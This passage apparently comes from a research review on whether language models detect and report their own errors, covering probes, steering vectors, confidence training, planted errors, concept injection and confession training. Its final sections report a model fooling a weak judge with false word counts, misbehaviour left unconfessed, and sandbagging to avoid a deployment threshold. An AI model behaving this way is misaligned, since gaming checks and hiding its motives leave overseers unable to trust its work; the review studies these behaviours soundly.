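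The model did represent the correct total, 13, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B a probe could read it only in the upper layers. Information passes upward through the layers, so a total that forms near the top comes too late for a comparison made in the middle layers. When the researchers added the hidden state from layer 22 back in at layer 1, they reported that accuracy on the second kind of error improved by around 81%, with little loss on the first kind. Similar repairs brought significant gains in two of the other models. Phi-3-Mini was the only model whose middle layers contained much information about the correct total, and it was also the best at catching matching errors.

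This result comes closer to proving the third view than any result from a probe alone, because detection improved when the researchers moved the information. It applies to models with under 4 billion parameters that were judging someone else's solution without being able to reason first. A model that writes a chain of thought can get around the obstacle by redoing the sum, which puts "13" in the text, where it enters at the first layer and can be compared with 16.

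### What sets off a reflection

If an error signal does not reliably trigger reflection, something else in the hidden states must. Researchers have looked for it by altering those states and checking whether the model writes words like "wait".

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran both models on the same chains of thought and recorded the hidden states roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the text backtracked. Subtracting the average hidden state from these gave a steering vector for each model. Adding either vector made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often but did not have this effect on the base model. The base model's vector did not directly favour the word "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract.

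The experiment shows that the base model already contained a representation that can trigger backtracking once fine-tuning has connected it to that behaviour. This goes a little further than the finding that models learn the word "wait" from training data, because it concerns what they learn to respond to. It is unknown whether the representation stands for doubt, the end of a line of thought, or something else. The vector's direction was active through much of the text where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. Adding random noise also made "wait" more common, though the steering vector had a much larger effect. These results come from one model, and the researchers did not check whether the direction was more active after wrong steps than after right ones.

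In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied the same pair of models with a crosscoder, a tool that splits the hidden states of two models into a shared set of recurring components called features. From 32,768 features, they picked the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" just before the word appeared and the 50 that most lowered it. They strengthened or reversed each feature while the reasoning model looked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Strengthening one feature made the model conclude, and reversing it made the model look for another possibility. Other features sent it back to its first approach or made it repeat that it did not know.

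The features therefore affect both the word "wait" and the kind of reasoning that follows. This doesn't show that they are related to errors, since the researchers chose them for their effect on the word. On 100 MATH500 problems, steering with each of four features lengthened the typical response by 21% to 45%. Accuracy was 81% without steering, between 79% and 84% with three of the features, and 61% with the fourth, so the extra text brought no clear benefit.

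Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, gave models solutions that contained a planted error. Each solution ended with a prompt to answer (such as "Answer"), a neutral symbol (such as "#") or a prompt to reconsider (such as "Wait"). Qwen2.5-3B reached the right answer 5% of the time after a prompt to answer, 30% after a neutral symbol and 40% after a prompt to reconsider. For Gemma3-4B, the figures were 15%, 34% and 59%. The researchers built steering vectors from the differences between these conditions and used them to increase or reduce reflection. Suppressing reflection was considerably easier than inducing it.

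The vectors show that a single direction can control how far a model reworks a flawed solution, but not what would make it do so unprompted, because the experimenters supplied the cue and every solution contained an error. The cue may not need to express doubt, since Qwen2.5-3B was right 46% of the time after "Then" and 36% after "Wait". This suggests that much of the benefit came from continuing to reason. Gemma3-4B, however, did better after "Oops" (70%) than after any of the original cues, so the suggestion of a mistake may have helped there.

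A model can also revise an answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model that reasons in its hidden states rather than in words. On 32% of questions, it settled on one option for several steps and then switched to another. In 72% of these reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, against 25% expected by chance. About half the reversals ended on the right answer. These revisions can't be copied phrasing, and counting uses of "wait" would miss any similar ones in an ordinary model.

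### The missing experiment

None of these interventions altered only the information about correctness. An experiment would decide between the second and third views by finding the part of a hidden state that separates wrong steps from right ones, changing only that part, and measuring how often the model reconsiders without being asked. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 come close, one by altering correctness in a tiny model and the other by altering confidence in large ones.

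Nwadike and colleagues trained a model of only 3 million parameters on a puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. The model writes "BACK" whenever it undoes a move. A program can check whether the target is still reachable from any position, so every step has an exact label. By the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers then steered the model along directions for correctness found by three different methods, but none reliably helped. In one of the better results, 5 of 256 problems went from wrong to right and 3 went from right to wrong. Steering changed how often the model backtracked, but not in any consistent pattern.

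Researchers therefore cannot always use a signal they can read to control a model's reasoning. The training data may partly explain this result. The model learned from solutions written by a search program that sometimes abandoned good positions. In one published example, the numbers are 1, 2, 6, 8, 25 and 50, and the target is 202. The program multiplies 8 by 25 to get 200, goes back, tries two other openings, and then returns to 200 and adds 2. Such examples do little to teach a model to link backtracking with dead ends. Similarly, fine-tuning on chains of thought that recheck right answers may do little to teach a model to link rechecking with errors.

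Cheng and colleagues studied unrequested backtracking in three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters: Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's fine-tuned version of Qwen. Wherever a model proposed an answer, they added a sentence asking for its confidence from 0 to 9, and built a steering vector from the difference between high and low ratings. They applied this vector to the original text, without the added sentence. Subtracting the vector at the end of a proposed answer raised the probability that the next word would be "wait", "but" or a similar word by 0.36 to 0.42, while adding it lowered that probability by 0.22 to 0.34.

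The confidence vector seems to do more than trigger the word "wait". A second vector, built from the difference between a response's final proposal and its earlier ones, controlled backtracking about as well but barely changed the model's stated confidence. The confidence vector also kept 89% of its effect when the researchers largely removed differences in where high and low ratings occurred in a response. When they kept steering the models toward higher confidence after an early proposal, the models made about four fewer additional proposals on average, with little loss of accuracy.

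This is the best evidence so far that an internal state resembling confidence can cause spontaneous reflection, and it supports the second view. It is less clear how much the models rely on that state without intervention, and Cheng and colleagues caution that steering does not show this. At full strength, the added vector was as long as a typical hidden state, which is a very large change. In ordinary responses, stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.15 with whether the model stopped at a given proposal, and close to zero in responses that ended with a wrong answer. The highest possible correlation was about 0.59, because few proposals are final. On a smaller test set, confidence measured from the hidden states along the confidence vector correlated more strongly with stopping, at 0.49 for Olmo 3 and 0.64 for Qwen 3, but showed no relation to it in DeepSeek's model.

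The intervention also changed confidence rather than information about correctness. Across the three models, 84% to 89% of responses contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed about five to nine times on average before it stopped. Repeating the answer didn't make it more correct, so a change in correctness can't explain why the model stopped when it did. Growing confidence or a learned habit of checking several times might explain it.

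Activation patching between matched flawed and clean solutions, like those in the OLMo-3 test, would come closer to the missing experiment if the patch carried the error signal and not just the wrong number. But Lu's results suggest that models may have no signal for correctness apart from their own belief. If so, the closest possible experiment would be one that alters the model's confidence.

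## What models learn when they are trained to reflect or to state confidence

Training might give a model a signal for correctness separate from its own belief, even if it starts without one. Developers can grade the model's answers, then reward confidence that matches the grades or reflections that identify real errors. But training can also reward reliance on anything that accompanies correctness in the training data. The model may therefore learn a proxy that is easier to compute but fails in cases where it doesn't match correctness.

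### Predicting one's own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict how well they would do on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without a chain of thought. Each answer was a single letter, so the researchers could read off the probability of every option. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option.

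To train each model, the researchers added a small set of adjustable weights and a probe on the last layer. The probe gave the model's confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and training brought that number closer to the original model's accuracy. The adjusted copy could no longer answer questions, so strictly speaking it was predicting the original model's accuracy rather than its own. The researchers then tested it on topics absent from its training data, such as philosophy and ophthalmology.

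The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first comes from a percentage the model wrote and the second from the probe. Probes often detect information that stated confidence lacks, so the change of method may account for part of the gain. A probe trained on the unadjusted model would have shown how much.

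### Confidence that follows consistency

A correlation of 0.73 sounds like successful tracking, but Yax and colleagues also compared confidence with the consistency of a model's answers, meaning how far its probability is concentrated on a single option:

consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M, where H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here M is the number of options, pⱼ is the probability of option j, and H(p) is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

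Suppose a model gives 95% probability to one wrong option out of four and divides the other 5% equally among the rest. The entropy is about 0.253 and log 4 is about 1.386, so consistency is 1 − 0.253/1.386, or about 0.82. Accuracy is only 0.017. If the 95% were on the right option, consistency would still be 0.82. Confidence that matched consistency would therefore be 0.82 in both cases, which is far too high in the first.

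On the medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

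The likely reason is that the test closely resembled the training. The arithmetic test was multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training questions included multiplication by larger numbers as well as addition and subtraction of one-digit numbers. When the researchers gave arithmetic-trained models the academic and medical questions, confidence again followed consistency. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

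The models' confidence began to follow consistency early in training. Later it came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but outside arithmetic this did not carry over to the test topics. Yax and colleagues compare the later stage to an outside observer learning from examples which kinds of question a model gets right. They regard tracking consistency as more first-person self-knowledge, because consistency is a property of the model's own state.

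A probe on the last layer might pick up consistency easily just because the model computes its output probabilities from that layer. To test this, the researchers repeated the training with the probe halfway up the network. Confidence still followed consistency, but most of its ability to follow accuracy on arithmetic disappeared.

Consistency is a useful proxy for correctness when a model knows its subject, because the answers it gives consistently are usually right. Checking consistency will catch errors when the model's answers vary but miss the errors it repeats. This agrees with Lu's finding that simple directions for correctness mostly followed a model's belief in its answer. The implications for reflection in a chain of thought are less clear, because there a model can redo a calculation.

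### Knowledge of oneself or of the question

A model could also predict its own accuracy by estimating how hard a question is for models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for self-knowledge beyond this in 20 released models, from Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before each model attempted a question, they asked it whether it could answer. They then checked, in pairs of models, whether the one that predicted success did better than the one that predicted failure.

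The relation was very weak, averaging 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It vanished among models of similar overall accuracy, so it probably arose because stronger models answer yes more often. A model's confidence predicted another model's accuracy about as well as it predicted its own.

A second set of mathematics problems seemed to be an exception, with an average of 0.072. The effect came from pairs in which one model had been trained to reason and the other had not. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it and reported the result. This is a sensible way to answer, but it doesn't require the models to know their own abilities beforehand.

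These models fail Nisbett and Wilson's test of beating an observer's guess. The paper also compares several models with the consensus of all the models, which predicted a model's accuracy better than the model itself did in six of seven cases. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between pairs, because averaging many judgements removes noise, so the consensus could beat even a model that had some private knowledge. The yes-or-no question might also miss a weak signal that a probe or a finer scale would pick up.

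Moran and Whiting found some evidence that models don't use all the available information when they judge whether they can answer a question. They trained a simple classifier on the question and on surface features of the model's reasoning about whether it could answer, including its use of "wait", "maybe" and "guess". On three of the six benchmarks, the classifier predicted correctness better than the model's own verdicts did. For GPT-4o on academic questions, the AUROC was 0.71 for the classifier and 0.63 for the model. The classifier had the advantage of learning from marked answers, but a model could be trained the same way.

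### Rewarding models for knowing what they know

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models to report whether they knew the answer to a trivia question. They asked a model each question directly and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. The model earned one point for a right answer and another if its yes or no matched whether it had answered correctly. The researchers made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, moved the weights toward the changes that had scored well, and repeated the cycle.

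Training raised d' from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02 in five open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Here d' measures how well a model's claims to know an answer separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.94 and 0.95 without this training. The published figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B show that it improved by making fewer false claims to know. Before training, it claimed to know the answer to about 58% of the questions it got right and 50% of those it got wrong. After training, the first figure was still 58%, but the second had fallen to 23%.

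The same model also allows a comparison of training signals.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | d' | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 42.9% |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.24 | 44.2% |
| Supervised training on whether its answers were right | 0.40 | 38.8% |
| Calibration training | 0.43 | 41.8% |
| Reward for matching self-reports only | 0.65 | 35.7% |
| Standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.70 | 42.8% |
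| Reward for both, by random changes to the weights | 0.93 | 41.9% |

The reward for right answers alone, which resembles the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, hardly improved the model's knowledge of itself. Calibration training cut the expected calibration error from 80.4% to 7.8% but improved d' only modestly, since a model can be well calibrated without being sensitive. In a first attempt with the reward for matching self-reports, the model replied "I don't know" to every question and denied knowing any answer, which made its self-reports almost perfect. The figures in the table come from a second attempt with smaller training steps.

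The improvement carried over to three other sets of factual questions. In one test, the researchers first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia. Its d' on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although the self-report training included none of them.

This is good evidence that training can teach more than a list of familiar topics, but weaker evidence that the model detects errors. Accuracy on the fictional test was near 51%, so the test presumably mixed taught and untaught questions, and the model might have recognised the ones it had seen. Consistency would also explain the result, because a model should answer more consistently where it has learned an answer. Park and colleagues controlled for several biases but not for consistency, the signal that carried over between subjects in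 the experiments by Yax and colleagues. The two studies are therefore compatible. Training can make a model's self-reports depend on how consistently it gives an answer, and the best test of whether training can do more is to use questions that the model reliably gets wrong.

### Training on planted errors

A model that can predict its accuracy may still not notice a mistake in the middle of a solution. A direct way to teach this is to put mistakes into worked solutions and train the model to correct them. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained between one and four wrong steps, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. The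 researchers did not train the models to write the wrong steps themselves.

The models' accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about 10 points and Gemma gained nothing. To find out why, the researchers cut solutions off just after the first error and had the trained models continue them. Some errors came from the program that had planted errors in the training data. Others were real mistakes made by a version of the model trained only on error-free solutions.

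| Model and task | Flagged planted errors | Flagged real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

In multiplication, where Qwen2.5 flagged most of the real errors, it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones. Sometimes it flagged an error and then repeated the same wrong step. It is unclear how often this happened, because the paper's discussion calls it almost universal when a model flags an error without fixing it, but the results put it at 25% of failed corrections for Qwen2.5 on multiplication.

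The planted errors were realistic. For multiplication, the program that planted them exactly reproduced 95% to 99% of a sample of real errors, given 10,000 attempts at each. But they occurred in different places from real errors. A planted error usually falls where the model would have written something else, so the model can learn to flag any step that differs from the one it would have produced. That doesn't help it catch its own errors, because when it redoes a step it got wrong, it tends to get the same result. This explanation goes a little beyond what Wu and colleagues tested, but it fits their finding that sampling the models' continuations more randomly made little difference. It would also make the failure similar to what happens when a model's confidence follows the consistency of its answers.

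This result is a reason for some caution about using planted errors as a test. OLMo-3's d' of 1.29 was measured on planted errors, and the model may be worse at catching its own. The drop may be less steep than in these small models, since OLMo-3 did not learn to reflect from planted errors. The Sudoku and multiplication experiments also didn't measure how often the models flagged a correct step as a mistake, so they give no d' to compare with OLMo-3's.

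### What pretraining already teaches

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* found that pretrained models can correct many planted errors without being trained to reflect, when "Wait," is added to a flawed chain of thought. On school mathematics problems, the researchers compared this prompt with no prompt and with "Wait, I made a mistake". After "Wait,", the partly trained OLMo-2 models only sometimes wrote that something was wrong. When they did, they reached the right answer about as often as with "Wait, I made a mistake", but otherwise they did no better than with no prompt. Stating that there was an error therefore seems to have helped, and models with more pretraining did so more often.

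This appears to contradict the failure of training on planted errors. Ordinary text may teach correction better than a program that inserts errors at random, since people who correct themselves in writing are usually correcting mistakes they really made. However, the study did not examine which texts were responsible, and it found a similar gap between planted and real errors. On the models' own mistakes in school mathematics, the rate at which they admitted an error rose steadily with the amount of pretraining (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of computing power), but the share they then corrected rose much less reliably (0.26).

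Part of this gap comes from the choice of questions, because the researchers kept only those that every version of a given size had failed. Every chain of thought in the study was also wrong, so a model that had only become more likely to admit mistakes would show the same rise. The results show that pretraining gives models the ability to correct errors, but leave open whether it also leads them to start doing so.

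### Rewarding good reflections

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, rewarded the reflections themselves. They first had each model criticise its own solutions, then fine-tuned it on only the critiques that reached the right answer. Next they used reinforcement learning, with another language model, such as GPT-4o, scoring the reflections in each response from 0 to 10. Reflections that found fault with a right step or approved a wrong one scored at most 2. Those that named an error precisely and fixed it scored higher, and the top scores went to those that checked a result by a different method or broke out of a loop.

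This reward is much closer to the definition of tracking than one that counts uses of "wait". Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 58.5% to 65.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. On a smaller model, combining the reflection score with a reward for correct answers worked better than using either alone.

The evidence that reflection itself improved is harder to interpret. The paper's main measure is the share of reflective words that appear in responses with a correct final answer, which rose from 0.38 to 0.54. If a model used the same number of these words in every response, this share would equal its accuracy, so the share can rise because accuracy rises, with no change in reflection. At the same accuracy, the share would be lower for a model that reflected more on the problems it struggled with.

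A test on another model's solutions to the AIME 2024 problems is more informative. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model changed 3.3% of the answers from wrong to right and 6.7% from right to wrong. After both stages of training, the figures were 30% and 3.3%, and accuracy after its critique was 50%. But the trained model solved 63.1% of the same problems when it worked alone, so it would have scored higher without the other model's solutions. The training clearly made it less likely to be misled by a flawed solution. Some of the improvement may come from starting again more often, which is useful but doesn't require locating the error.

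The judge's published prompt contains the problem, the model's reasoning and an instruction to check the mathematics, but no answer key. If the judge misses an error, the model gets a good score for a reflection that only looks thorough.

### Which signals favour tracking

Training encourages a model to imitate checking when the model can earn the reward without detecting errors. Training on another model's reasoning has this weakness, and the experiments with traces cut at different lengths suggest that models pick up the habit of checking but little of the skill. Training on planted errors has it too, because a model can find them by noticing steps it would not have written. Rewarding only the final answer is less misleading, though it doesn't discourage empty checks.

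Training signals based on a model's own current answers look better, provided that the model is penalized both for endorsing a wrong answer and for rejecting a right one. Using the model's own answers isn't enough, as the weak result of supervised training in the Qwen2.5-1.5B table shows. Wu and colleagues argue that the failure they report helps explain why reinforcement learning on a model's own errors works, though they did not run that comparison. Results from OLMo-3 offer some support, since its d' on planted errors rose during reinforcement learning, as did its false alarms.

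None of these methods has been shown to make a model detect, from its internal state alone, an error that it makes confidently every time. To catch such errors, a model probably has to be trained to seek evidence that its first answer didn't use, for instance by substituting a solution back into the equation or running a program. Wang and colleagues' judge scores such checks highest, but the paper doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from these checks.

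## How far models' reports about their own internal states can be trusted

A model that writes "wait, that is wrong" often then explains what went wrong. The explanation might draw on the model's internal state, or the model might make up an explanation that fits the text so far, as people in choice-blindness experiments did when they gave reasons for choosing a face they had actually rejected.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the method it used. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the model estimates roughly how large the answer is, another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When someone asks how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model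 learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. If so, nothing in that training would make its explanation match its method.

The model's written reasoning can be just as misleading. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers saw it compute the square root of 64 internally, as its reasoning described. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its reasoning sometimes described a calculation of which they found no trace. Their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one, as they did with the two paths for addition.

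### Concept injection

These cases show that models sometimes give false accounts of themselves, but not that they always do. To find out whether a report can depend on an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is, and one way to know is to put it there. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with a method called concept injection:

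1. The researcher makes a vector for a concept, such as bread. The model reads "Tell me about bread", and the researcher records its hidden state just before the reply and subtracts the average for many other words.
2. A prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.
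3. The researcher adds the vector to the hidden states at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. Each hidden state h becomes h + αv, where v is the vector and α sets its strength. The text of the prompt stays the same.
4. In control trials, the model gets the same prompt with nothing added.
5. Another model grades the replies. A success has to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept, and the report has to come before the concept's name.

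The last condition matters because the vector pushes the model toward writing about bread. A model that had already written the word could infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. It never reported an injected thought in 100 control trials. The success rate is somewhat inflated because Lindsey chose the layer and strength after trying many, but the model clearly distinguished the two kinds of trial. If its true false-alarm rate were 0.5%, d' would be about 1.7. The criterion would also be about 1.7, indicating a strong bias against reporting an injected thought.

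Lindsey also tested two other explanations. The vectors did not simply make the model agreeable, since they did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. The model also did not seem to be claiming an injected thought as an excuse to mention the concept, since it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials when the prompt let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing.

One of the failures looks a lot like a reflection in a chain of thought. After an injection of "amphitheaters", the model wrote that it noticed nothing and began to describe its state as its typical "amphitheaters". It then wrote "wait, that's odd" and reported the injected thought. The reflection responded to a real anomaly, but the model could have found it by reading the out-of-place word it had just written. A reflection can therefore track a problem without any access to the model's internal state.

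The model did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Reflection in ordinary use is closer to this condition, since nobody tells the model to look for anything. Even in the successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected the injection and named the concept. Its descriptions of how the thought felt may be invented.

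### Disowning a word

A second experiment is closer to ordinary error detection, because the prompt doesn't mention injected thoughts. Opus 4.1 read a sentence and was asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether the reply was intended or an accident. The model usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

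Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but injected the vector for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the word appeared as its reply. The model now accepted the word as intentional more often, and made up a reason for having thought of it. Vectors for randomly chosen words had less effect. Injecting the "bread" vector later, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, had no similar effect.

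To judge that "bread" was an accident, the model has to compare the word with something. It could reread the sentence and work out again what it would have said, or it could use hidden states from when it first read the sentence. The injection changed the model's judgment by altering those earlier hidden states while leaving the text the same. This judgment therefore depends at least partly on an internal record from before the word appeared. A similar record could help a model detect when it has written a different number from the one it was about to write.

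But the record reflects what the model was going to say, not whether it is true. If the model was going to write 26, the record will agree with 26 even if 26 is wrong. Small models trained on planted errors had much the same weakness with their own mistakes.

The model also seems to use different mechanisms in the two experiments. Injection changed its verdict on "bread" most effectively at a layer slightly past the middle, but did not change the verdict at the layer that worked best for reporting injected thoughts. A model that succeeds at one kind of self-report may therefore fail at another.

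### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey's success rate combines detecting an injection with naming the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured the two separately in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. Llama's highest rates were 32% for detection and 13% for naming. Neither model reported an injected thought in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

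The most common wrong guess for both models was "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Their guesses in general leaned toward concrete, pleasant and common words. Wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, and right ones often came much later. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. In their account, a right guess comes from the vector, which keeps pushing the model toward the concept as it writes.

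Some of the apparent detection probably comes from a willingness to agree with strange claims. At many layers, an injection made Qwen about as likely to report a thought in another model as in itself, though it had no evidence about the other model. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16% it agreed that someone was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than either, so some real detection probably remains, but the raw rates overstate it. Lederman and Mahowald also lost confidence in their earlier claim that the models had direct access to their states, after finding that the main evidence for it largely reflected the length of the prompts.

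It is also unclear what kind of event the models detect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials without an injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often classified these trials as injections. When given a choice between injection, text manipulation and no intervention, neither model could reliably tell the first two apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original test may show only a general sensitivity to irregularity.

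A general signal that something is irregular could still help catch errors, since a model doesn't need to know where an irregularity came from to start checking its work. A bigger problem is that many errors are not irregular. A wrong sum can look just like a right one, unlike an injected thought about bread that has nothing to do with the conversation. Concept injection shows that a model's report can depend on its internal state, but it doesn't show that ordinary mistakes change that state enough for the model to detect them.

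### The circuit behind the report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how an injected thought leads to a report of it, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. By default, features in the later layers, called gates, push the model to answer "No". In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of other features, called evidence carriers, each respond weakly to disturbances in a particular direction. Together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to report the injected thought. Naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers.

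Three interventions from the two studies affected detection and naming differently.

| Intervention | Effect on reporting an injected thought | Effect on naming the concept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the concept's name in Qwen3-235B's earlier reply | Rose by at most 11.4 points | Rose by up to 17.7 points | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Stop the injection before Qwen3-235B replies | Little change | Fell sharply at later layers | Lederman and Mahowald |
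| Return Gemma's gates to their level without an injection | Fell from 39.5% to 10.1% | Fell from 57.7% to 46.2% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |

For the naming figures in the last row, the researchers wrote the start of Gemma's reply so that it had to name a concept, whether or not it would have reported one. Gemma could often name the concept even when it would have denied detecting one.

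*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell where a disturbance is. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or at none, and asked three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters to choose the right token or answer "none". On average, the models found the right token in 44% to 66% of the injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the tokens. These rates overstate how well the models locate concepts in general, because the researchers kept only the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, also picked a token in 37% of trials without an injection.

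Zou and colleagues found that one group of attention heads influenced whether a model reported a change, while one or two heads in a later layer influenced which token it chose. Resetting the first group could make the model answer "none" even when the later heads still carried the change's location.

Detecting a problem, locating it and identifying it are partly separate abilities. In a written calculation, however, the model can also locate and identify an error by rereading the text. A reader can check the model's explanation in the same way, so it hardly matters where the explanation came from. But a reader can't use the text to check claims about the model's motives or hidden method, such as a claim that it carried the 1. Those claims deserve much less trust than a bare report that something is wrong.

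### How training changes what models report

Models seem to learn to detect injected thoughts after pretraining. The pretrained version of Gemma reported an injected thought about as often when there was none (about 42% of trials) as when there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B still couldn't tell these two kinds of trial apart after fine-tuning on example answers. It first succeeded after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. In follow-up experiments, training on the better answers alone did not produce the ability, and no single subject in the training data was essential. These results make it unlikely that the models were just copying introspective phrases from their training text.

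Other parts of training may hide the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's hidden states that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They interpret this as evidence that learned refusals suppress detection, but the model may only have become more likely to say yes, whether or not there was anything to detect. Its sensitivity (d') was about 1.81 after the change, and would have been about 1.85 before it if the original false-alarm rate were actually 0.1%, which would be hard to distinguish from zero.

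A vector trained to improve Gemma's reports is better evidence that the model can detect more than it normally reports. The vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points on 100 concepts outside the vector's training data, with no false alarms.

Lederman and Mahowald found a related effect in Qwen and Llama. Even when the models answered "no" after an injection, their middle layers favoured "yes" over "no" much more strongly than in control trials, and their late layers then suppressed that signal. The unused-signal view predicts this, though the signal here concerns an artificial disturbance rather than an error.

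### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to report real failures. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request and is then told to write a confession. The confession lists what the answer should have done, assesses whether it did so, and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge rewards the confession for honesty alone, and admitting a failure does not reduce the reward for the original answer.

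In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all answers, including those in which it behaved well. The share of misbehaviour it left unconfessed therefore depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of its answers, and about 7% if it misbehaved in 60%.

OpenAI also trained the model to write sentences of exact lengths, using a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. Over the same training, its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all such failures. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a true admission is easier to write and verify than a convincing lie. A critic in the LessWrong forum discussion *Being honest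 in confessions is the path of least resistance* replies that this doesn't help when a model falsely claims that nothing is wrong, because verifying that claim is as hard as checking the original answer.

According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not detected. Confession training can therefore get a model to report what it has already detected about its answer, but it offers little protection against undetected errors, for which reflection would be most useful.

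Follow-up results from Barak and colleagues suggest that confessions also report failures better than they explain them. Before a newer round of training, the model often expressed only uncertainty about whether its misbehaviour had broken an instruction. Afterwards, it was much more likely to admit this clearly. The exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), in which the model learns that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%. After training, it often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these cases as borderline.

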